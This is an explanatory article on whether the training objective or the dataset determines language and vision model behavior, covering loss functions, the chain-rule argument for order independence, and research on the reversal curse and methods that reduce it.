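# How different training objectives produce different behavior from the same data

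## What it means to keep the data and change the objective

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a quantity computed on a set of examples, called the training objective or loss. The objective determines which part of each example the network receives, what it must produce, and how errors count. The same text or images can be used with many objectives. With text, a network can learn to continue a sentence or to fill gaps in it. With images, it can learn to match two altered copies of one photograph. People who build these systems disagree about how much the choice of objective affects what the finished model knows and does, and one widely repeated view is that it hardly matters.

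The best-known statement of that position is a short blog post, James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), which draws on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker was struck by how alike the training runs were, and wrote that with enough parameters and training time, "pretty much every model" trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Betker reported that large image generators built on convolutional networks produced the same images as those built on transformers. Autoregressive sampling, which produces an image piece by piece, also gave the same images as diffusion, which starts from noise and refines the whole. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is determined by "your dataset, nothing else".

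The programmer Simon Willison reposted the core of the passage on a blog, and Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* makes a similar argument from history. It suggests that if nobody had invented AlexNet, the network that made the ImageNet photo collection famous, another architecture that could handle ImageNet might have come along. Without transformers, it adds, the field might have settled for an older design.

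Betker reported no measurements, and the post lists architecture, hyperparameters and optimizer as things that do not matter, but not the objective. The objective is included only implicitly, by the words "nothing else" and by the comparison of autoregressive models with diffusion models, which train on different losses. The claim is still worth testing in its full strength because, if data-dominance held, anyone able to read the dataset could predict what the trained system does without knowing how it was trained, and a developer who wanted different behavior would have to change the data.

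### Three versions of the claim

Data-dominance can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

- **Strict:** only the dataset matters. One clean case of two models with the same data, different objectives and different behavior is enough to refute this.
- **Limit:** objectives may lead to different models for a while, but they converge once data, capacity and training are large enough. Betker's condition of "enough weights and training time" puts the post closest to this version. A gap in a small experiment says little against it. A gap that persists or widens as models grow says much more.
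- **Comparative:** the data matters more than the objective. No single counterexample can refute this, since it concerns the relative size of two effects, and a test has to vary both.

### One sentence under three objectives

Language models work on tokens, the words or word fragments that software splits a text into. The model is a function with adjustable parameters, today usually a transformer, that takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of occurring at some position. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) describes a training loop that draws a stretch of text, collects the model's predictions, computes the loss, takes a gradient step and repeats. A gradient step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For text the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of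 the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Training changes the parameters only in response to predictions that the objective scores. The rest of the text influences them only to the extent that it helps with those predictions.

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The early bird catches the worm" as an example, and it serves well here if each word counts as one token. Under next-token prediction, also called causal or autoregressive language modeling, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the loss for a text of T tokens as

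L(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The model predicts each of the sentence's six words from the words before it, and the loss scores each prediction once. The model must predict "early" from "The" alone, and "worm" from the five words before it. The loss does not reward predicting "early" from "worm".

Masked language modeling hides a fixed share of the tokens and scores the model on restoring them. With two words hidden, the input becomes "The ■ bird catches the ■". If M is the set of hidden positions, here 2 and 6, the loss is

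L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the visible tokens), with i running over M.

With "early" and "worm" masked, the model can use "bird catches the" when it predicts "early". However, this pass scores only two words, while next-token prediction scores six. The model also predicts the two words independently, which Xiao and Zhu count as a drawback because "early" and "worm" are related in this sentence. Their textbook treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking that hides everything to the right of the current position.

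Masked diffusion changes the share. For each training example it draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, so the model sometimes has to restore one word from five and sometimes the whole sentence from almost nothing. In the simplest form, given by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, the loss is

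L(x) = E { (1/t) · Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | the visible tokens) }, with i running over the hidden positions.

E is the average over rates and over random choices of which tokens to hide. The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of tokens hidden, and therefore scored, at low rates. Because the model is trained at every rate, it can also generate text by starting with every token hidden and revealing tokens step by step. Wang and colleagues point out that this loss equals the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in a uniformly random order. Only the order of prediction varies, and the words keep their places in the sentence.

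### One image under three objectives

For images, researchers often care more about the representation, the vector of internal activations that the model computes for an input, than about generating new examples. To test it with a linear probe, they freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations, and measure the classifier's accuracy on a task such as identifying the object in a photograph.

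A reconstruction objective works much like masked language modeling. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that divides a photograph into a grid of 196 patches. Training removes 75% of them at random, and the encoder, which researchers keep after training, receives the remaining 49. A small decoder then predicts the pixels of the other 147, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, computed on the hidden patches only. The masking rate is high because a missing patch of sky is easy to extrapolate from its neighbours, while a missing word usually is not, so hiding only a few patches would make the task solvable with little grasp of objects or scenes.

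A joint-embedding objective scores no pixels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, make two views of each photograph by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The network turns each view into a vector z. For two views i and j of the same photograph the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log ( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ), with k running over all views in the batch except i.

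Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors from dissimilar ones. The default batch of 4,096 photographs gives 8,192 views, and the model must distinguish each view's one partner from 8,190 views of other photographs. This variant is contrastive because the denominator pushes the vectors of different photographs apart. Without some pressure of this kind, the network could achieve perfect similarity by giving every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse.

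A predictive-embedding objective hides part of the image, as reconstruction does, but the model predicts a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. The main family of these methods is called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version. Training picks four target blocks, each typically covering 15 to 20% of the picture, and a large context block, then removes any part of the context that overlaps the targets. One encoder processes the context, and a second processes the whole picture to supply the target vectors. A predictor uses the encoded context and a target's location to predict that target's vectors, and the loss is the squared distance between prediction and target. To reduce the risk of collapse, which exists here too, the second encoder is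 not updated by gradients, and its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes the result as prediction in one direction, from context to target, whereas joint-embedding methods compare two views symmetrically.

### Why the order of prediction might not matter

There is a serious theoretical argument for expecting no difference between some of these objectives, and it needs only elementary probability. The probability of a two-token text is the probability of one token times the probability of the other given the first, and it makes no difference which token comes first:

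p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂).

Each such way of writing a text's probability as a product of single-token predictions is a factorization. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) notes that a text of D tokens has D! factorizations, so the six-word proverb has 720. They all follow from the chain rule, which is exact. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that the rule assumes nothing about the data, and that modelling begins only when a network approximates the conditional probabilities.

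Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the general case in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. They write each conditional probability as a fraction. The numerator is the probability of the tokens predicted so far, including the new one, and the denominator is the probability of the same tokens without the new one. When the fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability of the full text, whatever order the tokens are predicted in.

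Papadopoulos and colleagues connect this to the loss. If P is the true distribution of texts and Q the distribution that the model has learned, then

expected loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the part of the loss that no model can reduce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero exactly when Q equals P. If a model trained forward and a model trained backward both bring D to zero, they have the same loss and describe the same distribution. The masked diffusion objective is an average over orders, so it has the same ideal solution. This is the strongest argument for the limit version of data-dominance, and it makes Betker's observation about autoregressive and diffusion generators unsurprising, at least for models close to a perfect fit.

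This argument applies only to total loss, though, and the computation needed to reach the same total can differ a great deal. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of the 81 expressions A × B = CD with one-digit factors. An ideal model reading from the left has a loss of ln 9, about 2.2, on each factor and none on the product, because the factors determine it. An ideal model reading 3 × 4 = 12 from the right has a loss of 1.91 on the 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and none on the 3. Both totals are about 4.4. But the forward model has to learn multiplication, while the backward model has to learn which factors can produce a given number. Factoring large numbers is believed to be far harder than multiplying them, so two models with the same ideal solution can have very different chances of reaching it.

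The equality also rests on conditions:

- Both models must have learned the true distribution, or at least have learned it equally well.
- The loss must be cross-entropy. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the result depends on this choice.
- Both models must be scored on the same complete text, cut into the same tokens, with a start symbol so that even the first prediction has something to condition on.

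Luo and colleagues found that several earlier comparisons of forward and backward models broke the last condition, some by omitting the start symbol and some by building a new tokenizer for the reversed text. They name Papadopoulos and colleagues among those who built a new tokenizer, but the main experiments in that paper tokenize the text with one tokenizer per language and then reverse the tokens.

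The measured gap is small but persistent. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained transformers of about 405 million parameters in both directions. The final backward loss was 0.76% higher than the forward loss in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap was much smaller in very small models, and it increased with context length. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers under their stricter protocol. Forward and backward models agreed closely from text to text, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models did consistently better, and their lead widened as model size increased from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Models trained on a fixed scrambled order did far worse than either. The limit version predicts that the gap should shrink with size, not widen, though 774 million parameters is still far from any limit.

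*Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (2025) makes the same distinction for image generators that emit patches in sequence: the patch order would not matter for a model that captured the distribution perfectly, but in practice it affects how well the model learns.

The theorem compares two models, each scored in the order it trained on, so it also does not guarantee that one model will give correct answers in an order that training never scored. In Kitouni and colleagues' two-token example, a network can assign a high value to p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) and a low one to p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂), because training did not force its two sets of outputs to be consistent. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when asked about B.

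Masked language modeling at a fixed rate fits the argument only loosely. Generating a text from scratch requires predictions from an almost empty context, and a model that always saw 85% of the tokens has hardly been trained to make them. The argument does not apply at all to contrastive objectives. Their loss depends on which views belong together and never assigns a probability to an image, so even a perfect solution need not describe the distribution of the data. The same holds for predictive-embedding objectives, whose targets are vectors that training produces. The chain rule therefore does not explain any resemblance between these models and generative ones.

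### Checking that only the objective changed

An experiment on the training objective should hold everything else fixed. In practice, changing the objective tends to change other things too, and some of those changes could cause a difference in behavior by themselves.

Changing the objective can also change the attention mask. In a transformer, each position computes its output by drawing on other positions, and the mask determines whether it can use only earlier positions (causal) or all of them (bidirectional). Next-token prediction needs the causal mask because otherwise the model could see the token it has to predict. Masked language modeling normally uses the bidirectional mask, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues include the masks in their definitions of the two losses. A difference between such models may therefore come from the prediction task or from the mask.

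Changing the objective also changes the number of scored tokens, even in a well-controlled comparison. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) switch one architecture between the two objectives while keeping its size and text the same. A sequence of 8,192 tokens still gives a training signal at practically every position under next-token prediction, but at only roughly 1,230 positions under masking at 15%. Raising the masking rate narrows this difference but removes context. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates from 20 to 50% and found that none was best for all tasks and model sizes, so a masked model that loses at one rate might have done better at another.

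Sometimes the network changes along with the objective. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The diffusion model had an extra module that supplies the current masking level, and it had 162.7 million parameters to the autoregressive model's 123.6 million, although Vicentino described the generation paradigm as the sole variable. The autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. Vicentino acknowledges that the difference in size might explain this. Kitouni and colleagues also started with a different architecture for each objective, but they found consistent results when they repeated their experiments with a single architecture, which makes their comparison considerably easier to trust.

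Differences in how models generate text can be mistaken for differences in what they learned. In Vicentino's experiment, 99.8% of the autoregressive stories began with the word "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion stories. But the autoregressive sampler ran at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded unlikely tokens, both of which favor the most common opening. The diffusion sampler started at a temperature of 1.2 and penalized repetition. Because the experiment had only one training run per objective and did not test either model with the other's sampler settings, it is unclear how much of the contrast the objective caused.

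The scoring method also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues estimated how much more training compute a masked diffusion model needs to match an autoregressive one. Their estimate was 17.8 times as much when they scored the diffusion models in the customary way, as an average over random token orders, and 12.8 times as much when they scored the same trained models in the order they generate text, most confident token first.

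Two models trained on the same photo collection may receive rather different images, because objectives differ in how much they rely on altering the photos. Contrastive training depends heavily on cropping and recoloring, whereas He and colleagues report that their masked autoencoder works with little or no alteration.

Two training runs with the same objective do not produce identical models. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the internal representations of a model that had spent most of its additional training on next-token prediction with those of a model trained on masking throughout, and found a divergence of 56.5%, where 0 means identical structure. Two masked models that differed only in their random seed diverged by 49.7%, so most of the overall figure would have appeared without any change of objective. The effect of the objective was clear only in the lowest eight layers, where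 the divergence was 5 to 44 times what the seeds produced.

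## The reversal curse under next-token prediction

A model trained by next-token prediction on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can learn who Tereshkova was and still be unable to name the first woman in space. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and tested for it on models that are now several generations old, but later work still builds on its dataset.

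### The original experiments

To ensure that the facts were not already in the models' training data, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate sentences, so that the models could learn that facts often occur both ways round. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained the finished model further on this small dataset, and asked about each fact in ten wordings that the training data did not contain.

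The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did well when questions kept the order of the training sentences. It gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the training sentence had put the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time when the name had come first. The second score was lower partly because the test required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match than names. When the questions reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

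A model with zero accuracy could still have partly learned the reversed facts, because the correct name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name, in three training runs at each of four model sizes. No run showed a statistically significant difference. Each test used only 30 pairs and could have missed a small benefit, but this is unlikely because the wrong name was slightly more probable on average in 11 of the 12 runs.

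Nothing the researchers tried made the models generalize. They varied the learning rate and batch size, switched to Llama-1, rewrote the facts as questions and answers, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 sentences.

The same pattern appeared when Llama-1 models trained on instructions for answering questions. The instructions covered 1,100 question-answer pairs and named either the question first ("Answer … with …") or the answer first ("Answer with … when you see …"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. The models were tested on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80% when the instructions had named the question first and below 7% when they had named the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attributed the correct answers in the second case to chance.

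Their test on real people is the best known and the weakest. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on, so the test cannot establish that the failed facts appeared in only one order. The 33% also counts a question as answered if one of ten attempts was right, and a stricter count gives 28%. The reverse questions covered only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so its score on those pairs in the original direction was necessarily 100%. Training to protect privacy might have made GPT-4 reluctant to answer, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance. The paper's main example was Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In the discussion of their post *LLMs trained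 on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the researchers conceded that this was a poor choice because his mother goes by several names.

### What each gradient step changes

The loss itself suggests why this happens. For the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the next-token loss is a sum of terms:

−log p(Daphne | start of text) − log p(Barrington | Daphne) − … − log p(director | Daphne Barrington is the) − …

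Each gradient step makes the description more probable after the name, and the name more probable at the start of a text. To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", however, the model needs to assign a high probability to "Daphne" after a text that contains the description. The loss has no term for that probability, because the name comes before the description in the training text. Training can raise it only as a side effect, by changing parameters that the forward and reverse predictions share.

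The size and direction of a training step depend only on how well the model predicts the film from Barrington's name. A step that adds information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington could also add information about Barrington to its representation of the film, but that second change wouldn't improve the prediction. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the opposite order had far less influence than examples in the same order, and seemed to contribute only by making the target words more probable in general.

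Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out the side effect exactly for a simplified transformer with one layer. Their training sentences have three tokens, A → B or B ← A, where the arrows represent a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". In this setting the model's answers depend only on a table Y with one row and one column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary:

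p(x | A →) = exp(Y(A, x)) / Σ exp(Y(A, x′)), with x′ running over the vocabulary.

All entries start at zero, so every token starts with probability 1/M. A gradient step on the sentence A → B, with learning rate η, adds η · (1 − p(B | A →)) to the entry Y(A, B) and subtracts η · p(x | A →) from every other entry Y(A, x) in A's row. It does not change any other row. Over many steps, Y(A, B), the weight from A to B, keeps growing, and p(B | A →) approaches 1. The weight from B to A, Y(B, A), is in B's row. If B appears in the data only as the last token of a sentence, no step changes B's row, and the model gives A a probability no higher than 1/M when asked for the reverse.

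The training set in this analysis also contains other pairs in both orders, which show that the two arrows are inverses. These pairs do not help, because training on each of their sentences changes only the row of that sentence's first token.

The proof covers a one-layer model, but real models have dozens of layers, and many predictions share the parameters in them. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order, with a vocabulary of 800 tokens. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but in the unseen direction the probability of the correct answer stayed at its starting level or fell. The tokens had no meaning outside the experiment, so the results cannot show how a model might handle relations it has already learned in earlier training.

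*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) ruled out a simpler explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, that the model fails because it has never had to produce the name. The training data included added examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset with no description in front of it. The fine-tuned model still failed on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. Apparently, the model has to be trained to predict the name while the description is visible. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) likewise found, with several training objectives, that models reverse a fact only if training makes the entity in question a prediction target.

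### What the corpus leaves open

In the one-layer model, the loss on A → B does not depend on B's row, so a row that gives the right answer and a row that gives a wrong name with near certainty fit the training data equally well. Large models share more parameters between predictions, but a corpus that contains only "A is B" still does not determine what should follow "B is". A model that answers correctly has generalized beyond the corpus, and whether it does depends on something other than the text it was trained on.

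It is also not always right to generalize from "A is B" to "B is A". Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both directions alike might teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". A commenter on the researchers' post noted that a white horse is a horse, but a horse need not be white. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task through relations. The model should infer "B is the child of A" from "A is the parent of B", and merely swapping A and B would be a mistake.

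Berglund and colleagues accept that language models learn what people write, which is not the same as what follows logically. But they argue that people often state a fact in both orders, so a good learner that sees one order should raise the probability of the other at least a little. Even a relation that cannot be reversed gives some reason to connect the two names. If A is B's mother, for example, sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely. The log-probabilities in the original experiment did not show even this weak association, which is hard to explain as justified caution about reversing "is".

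*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that separate two possible causes of the reversal curse, word order and a failure to learn which relations are inverses of each other. It attributes the curse to word order, because forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical once training included facts in both directions.

Models trained with next-token prediction can still learn to answer some reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the same loss and stated every fact in one direction only, but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. With them, a pretrained model with one billion parameters answered up to half of the reversed questions,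 compared with almost none without them.

One variant of the added sentence is "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The forward fact is that Alice's husband is Bob. If the model represents "Alice's husband" and "Bob" in similar ways, learning that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice also helps it learn that Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, assuming the model already represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of". Under the same assumption, forward facts alone give the correct name no advantage over the other candidates.

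This makes it hard to call the curse an inherent limit of next-token prediction, although half of the questions were still answered incorrectly. Berglund and colleagues varied the data and the model but never the objective, so their experiments alone cannot show that the objective causes the curse. Testing that requires training on the same sentences with another loss, such as a masked or any-order objective.

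### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The curse affects facts that a model stored in its weights during training. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact into the prompt instead, with three worked examples of the task, GPT-3 reversed it almost without error. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on it, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct name and three wrong ones. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, far below the 25% expected from guessing.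 The fine-tuned model always gave higher probability to names that had been prediction targets in training, regardless of the description.

The same sentences thus let a model answer the reversed question when they appear in its prompt, but not when it has only been trained on them. In the prompt, both the name and the description come before the question, so the causal attention mask lets the model attend to both. Without the sentences in the prompt, the model has to rely on whichever associations the loss strengthened during training.

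Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. They built an invented taxonomy of animals and objects that contained many related facts, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, more than expected by chance. They suggest that the related facts gave the model an indirect route to the reversal. For example, having learned that eagles have wings may help a model get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". The isolated facts about invented celebrities provide no such route, so they show the curse at its most severe.

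### Finding the answer with forward knowledge

A model that has learned only the forward direction does contain enough information to answer the reversed question, in principle. By Bayes' rule,

p(name | description) ∝ p(name) · p(description | name).

One could try every name and choose the one after which the model assigns the description the highest probability. A model that answers immediately does not do this search, but it can do better if it is given candidate names.

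In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on text about the invented celebrities. They then gave each model a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or as a multiple-choice question with four options. They scored answers to the open questions by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Four options |
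|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

When the training sentences put names first, the models almost always failed without answer options but got most questions right with them. When the sentences put descriptions first, the models could produce the right name unaided, yet did little better than chance at picking it from a list.

Lin and colleagues explain both rows by a bias toward recalling facts from names. When they told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, 70 to 100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject. Recalling facts this way works if the training text put names before descriptions. If it put descriptions first, the model cannot recall the fact from the name and may invent one. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton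 had composed it and chose Pendleton. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 did not help. Adding worked multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the success with names first that models do understand that A and B are the same. A simpler reading is that the model looks up each listed name in the forward direction and compares the result with the description. This would also explain why Lampinen and colleagues found no such success with four candidate names, since they compared the candidates' probabilities without showing the model the names.

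Models that write out their reasoning before answering can generate candidate answers and check each one. Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on celebrity facts in one direction, from name to description. They then trained it to reason about those facts, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. When asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist in turn, and rejected each because the description did not fit. Each check went from name to description, so the model did not have to reverse a fact.

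This raised accuracy well above that of plain fine-tuning, but accuracy remained far below what the same model achieved with the facts in the prompt. The search fails if the right name never comes up, and the model often checks its candidates unreliably. Searching would presumably also be less practical if the possible names included everyone in a large corpus rather than the 120 people here.

### The effect in recent models

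In 2026, models still almost always fail to reverse an isolated fact that they have seen in only one order, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment shows. In ordinary use of leading models, the gap between direct and reverse questions is much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement, testing 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions asked for the one that comes first. The comparison includes only facts that the model could complete when given the original passage up to the answer, so missing knowledge does not count as a failure to reverse.

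Without a reasoning phase, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the near-zero scores on invented celebrities, because Calderon and colleagues define the direction of a fact by a single passage, and other pages in the training data may well state it the other way round. Berglund and colleagues had already suspected that large, varied corpora would mask the curse this way, leaving it visible mainly for facts that people rarely write down. One critic of their paper argued that the curse therefore hardly matters, because any reversed question that people care about will show up in the data. Berglund and colleagues replied that a model meant to do original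 research may depend on facts too new or neglected to appear in both directions.

Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form. In this format the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine of the models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The results of Lin and colleagues cast doubt on this inference, because a model can choose the right answer from a list of options using forward associations alone.

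It is also uncertain why reasoning helps so much with these questions, because recalling a single fact from Wikipedia does not require several steps of deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models produce correct answers to simple factual questions that they would almost never produce without it. Part of the effect comes from related facts that the model writes down before answering. They also found that when the model makes up facts in its reasoning, the final answer is more likely to be false.

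## Reversed questions under masked and any-order objectives

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models with two losses on Berglund and colleagues' data about invented people to test whether next-token prediction causes the reversal curse.

### Filling blanks instead of continuing the text

Lv and colleagues' main test used GLM, a language model trained by autoregressive blank infilling. A span of tokens is removed from a text, and the model restores it token by token while attending to the text on both sides of the gap. GLM can also be trained on next-token prediction, so the researchers could fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same sentences with either objective. These sentences always put the name before the description. The test had 300 questions in each direction and counted only exact matches as correct. For comparison,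 the researchers also fine-tuned Llama, which supports only next-token prediction.

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name | Name from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Next-token prediction | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
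| Llama, 7 billion | Next-token prediction | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama, 13 billion | Next-token prediction | 58.7% | 0% |

With blank infilling, the two GLM models correctly answered about 80% of the reversed questions. They did better on these than on the forward questions, which Lv and colleagues attributed to names being shorter than descriptions. With next-token prediction, the same two models scored zero, as did Llama.

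The comparison within GLM is more informative than the one with Llama, which differs from GLM in architecture and pretraining, because the two versions of each GLM model started from identical weights and saw identical sentences. The versions trained with next-token prediction learned most of the facts, recalling about 70% of them in the forward direction. This refutes the strict version of data-dominance. However, the two versions also differed in their attention masks, because blank infilling lets the model see the text after the gap.

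Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to a similar objective with a fine-tuning method called BICO (bidirectional causal language model optimization). Llama encodes the distance between tokens and has only ever attended to earlier ones, so simply removing its causal mask would produce position signals it was not trained on. BICO therefore gives a token three places ahead the signal for three places back. It also replaces 15% of the tokens with a padding token that the rest of the text cannot attend to, and computes the loss only on the model's predictions for those positions. Half of the training steps still use next-token prediction, because models trained without such steps wrote long descriptions and had trouble stopping. After training, the causal mask is restored and the model generates text from left to right.

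BICO raised accuracy on the reversed questions from 0% to 68.3% for the smaller Llama and to 71.7% for the larger one, with no loss on the forward questions. In further tests on the smaller model, reducing the share of next-token steps to a quarter raised the reversed score to around 80%. At test time, the models trained with and without BICO have the same architecture and causal mask and generate text the same way, so the difference in accuracy must come from the weights that the two losses produced.

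Coda-Forno and colleagues separated the effect of the attention mask from that of the prediction task more directly. They trained BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with 340 million parameters, on the invented celebrities by masked language modeling. It answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, but 0% when training never masked the names, so bidirectional attention is not sufficient for reversal. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, which kept its causal mask, on texts that contained a masked copy of each sentence followed by the intact one. It answered 45.0% correctly, so bidirectional attention is not necessary either. Gemma also scored 0% when the masked copies never hid the names.

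BICO helped less on more practical tasks. Lv and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics problems, then tested it on versions that gave the answer and asked for one of the original quantities. BICO improved accuracy on these from 5.3% to 6.5%. They also trained the model on 100 Chinese phrases with English translations, then gave it the English and asked for the Chinese. Accuracy was 51% before training, 63% after next-token prediction and 69% after BICO.

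Neither blank infilling nor BICO helped models produce a description from a name when the training sentences put the description first. No model got more than 2% of these questions exactly right, although BICO made the correct description more probable. Exact matching is a strict test for long descriptions, but that can't fully explain the low scores, because the same models reproduced most descriptions exactly when the training sentences put the name first. Lv and colleagues suspect that pretrained models associate one person with many possible descriptions and so don't favor the one in the training data.

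### The factorization curse

Kitouni and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a more general failure. The chain rule gives a text of D tokens the same probability in all D! orders of prediction, but a trained network may not. It suffers from the factorization curse if, for some order σ other than the order σ₀ that it trained on,

Πₖ p(x_σ(k) | tokens earlier in σ) ≠ Πₖ p(x_σ₀(k) | tokens earlier in σ₀), with k running from 1 to D.

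Here x_σ(k) is the kth token in the order σ, and p is the probability the network assigns. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every trained network, because two such products are almost never exactly equal. In practice the size of the difference matters, because a model can be nearly perfect in the order it trained on and useless in another.

The definition does not involve "is" or any other relation between two entities. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of soccer players that lists each player's name before the player's nationality, position and statistics. A model may memorize every entry and still invent names when asked which players have a given nationality and position, because it was never trained to predict the name from the attributes.

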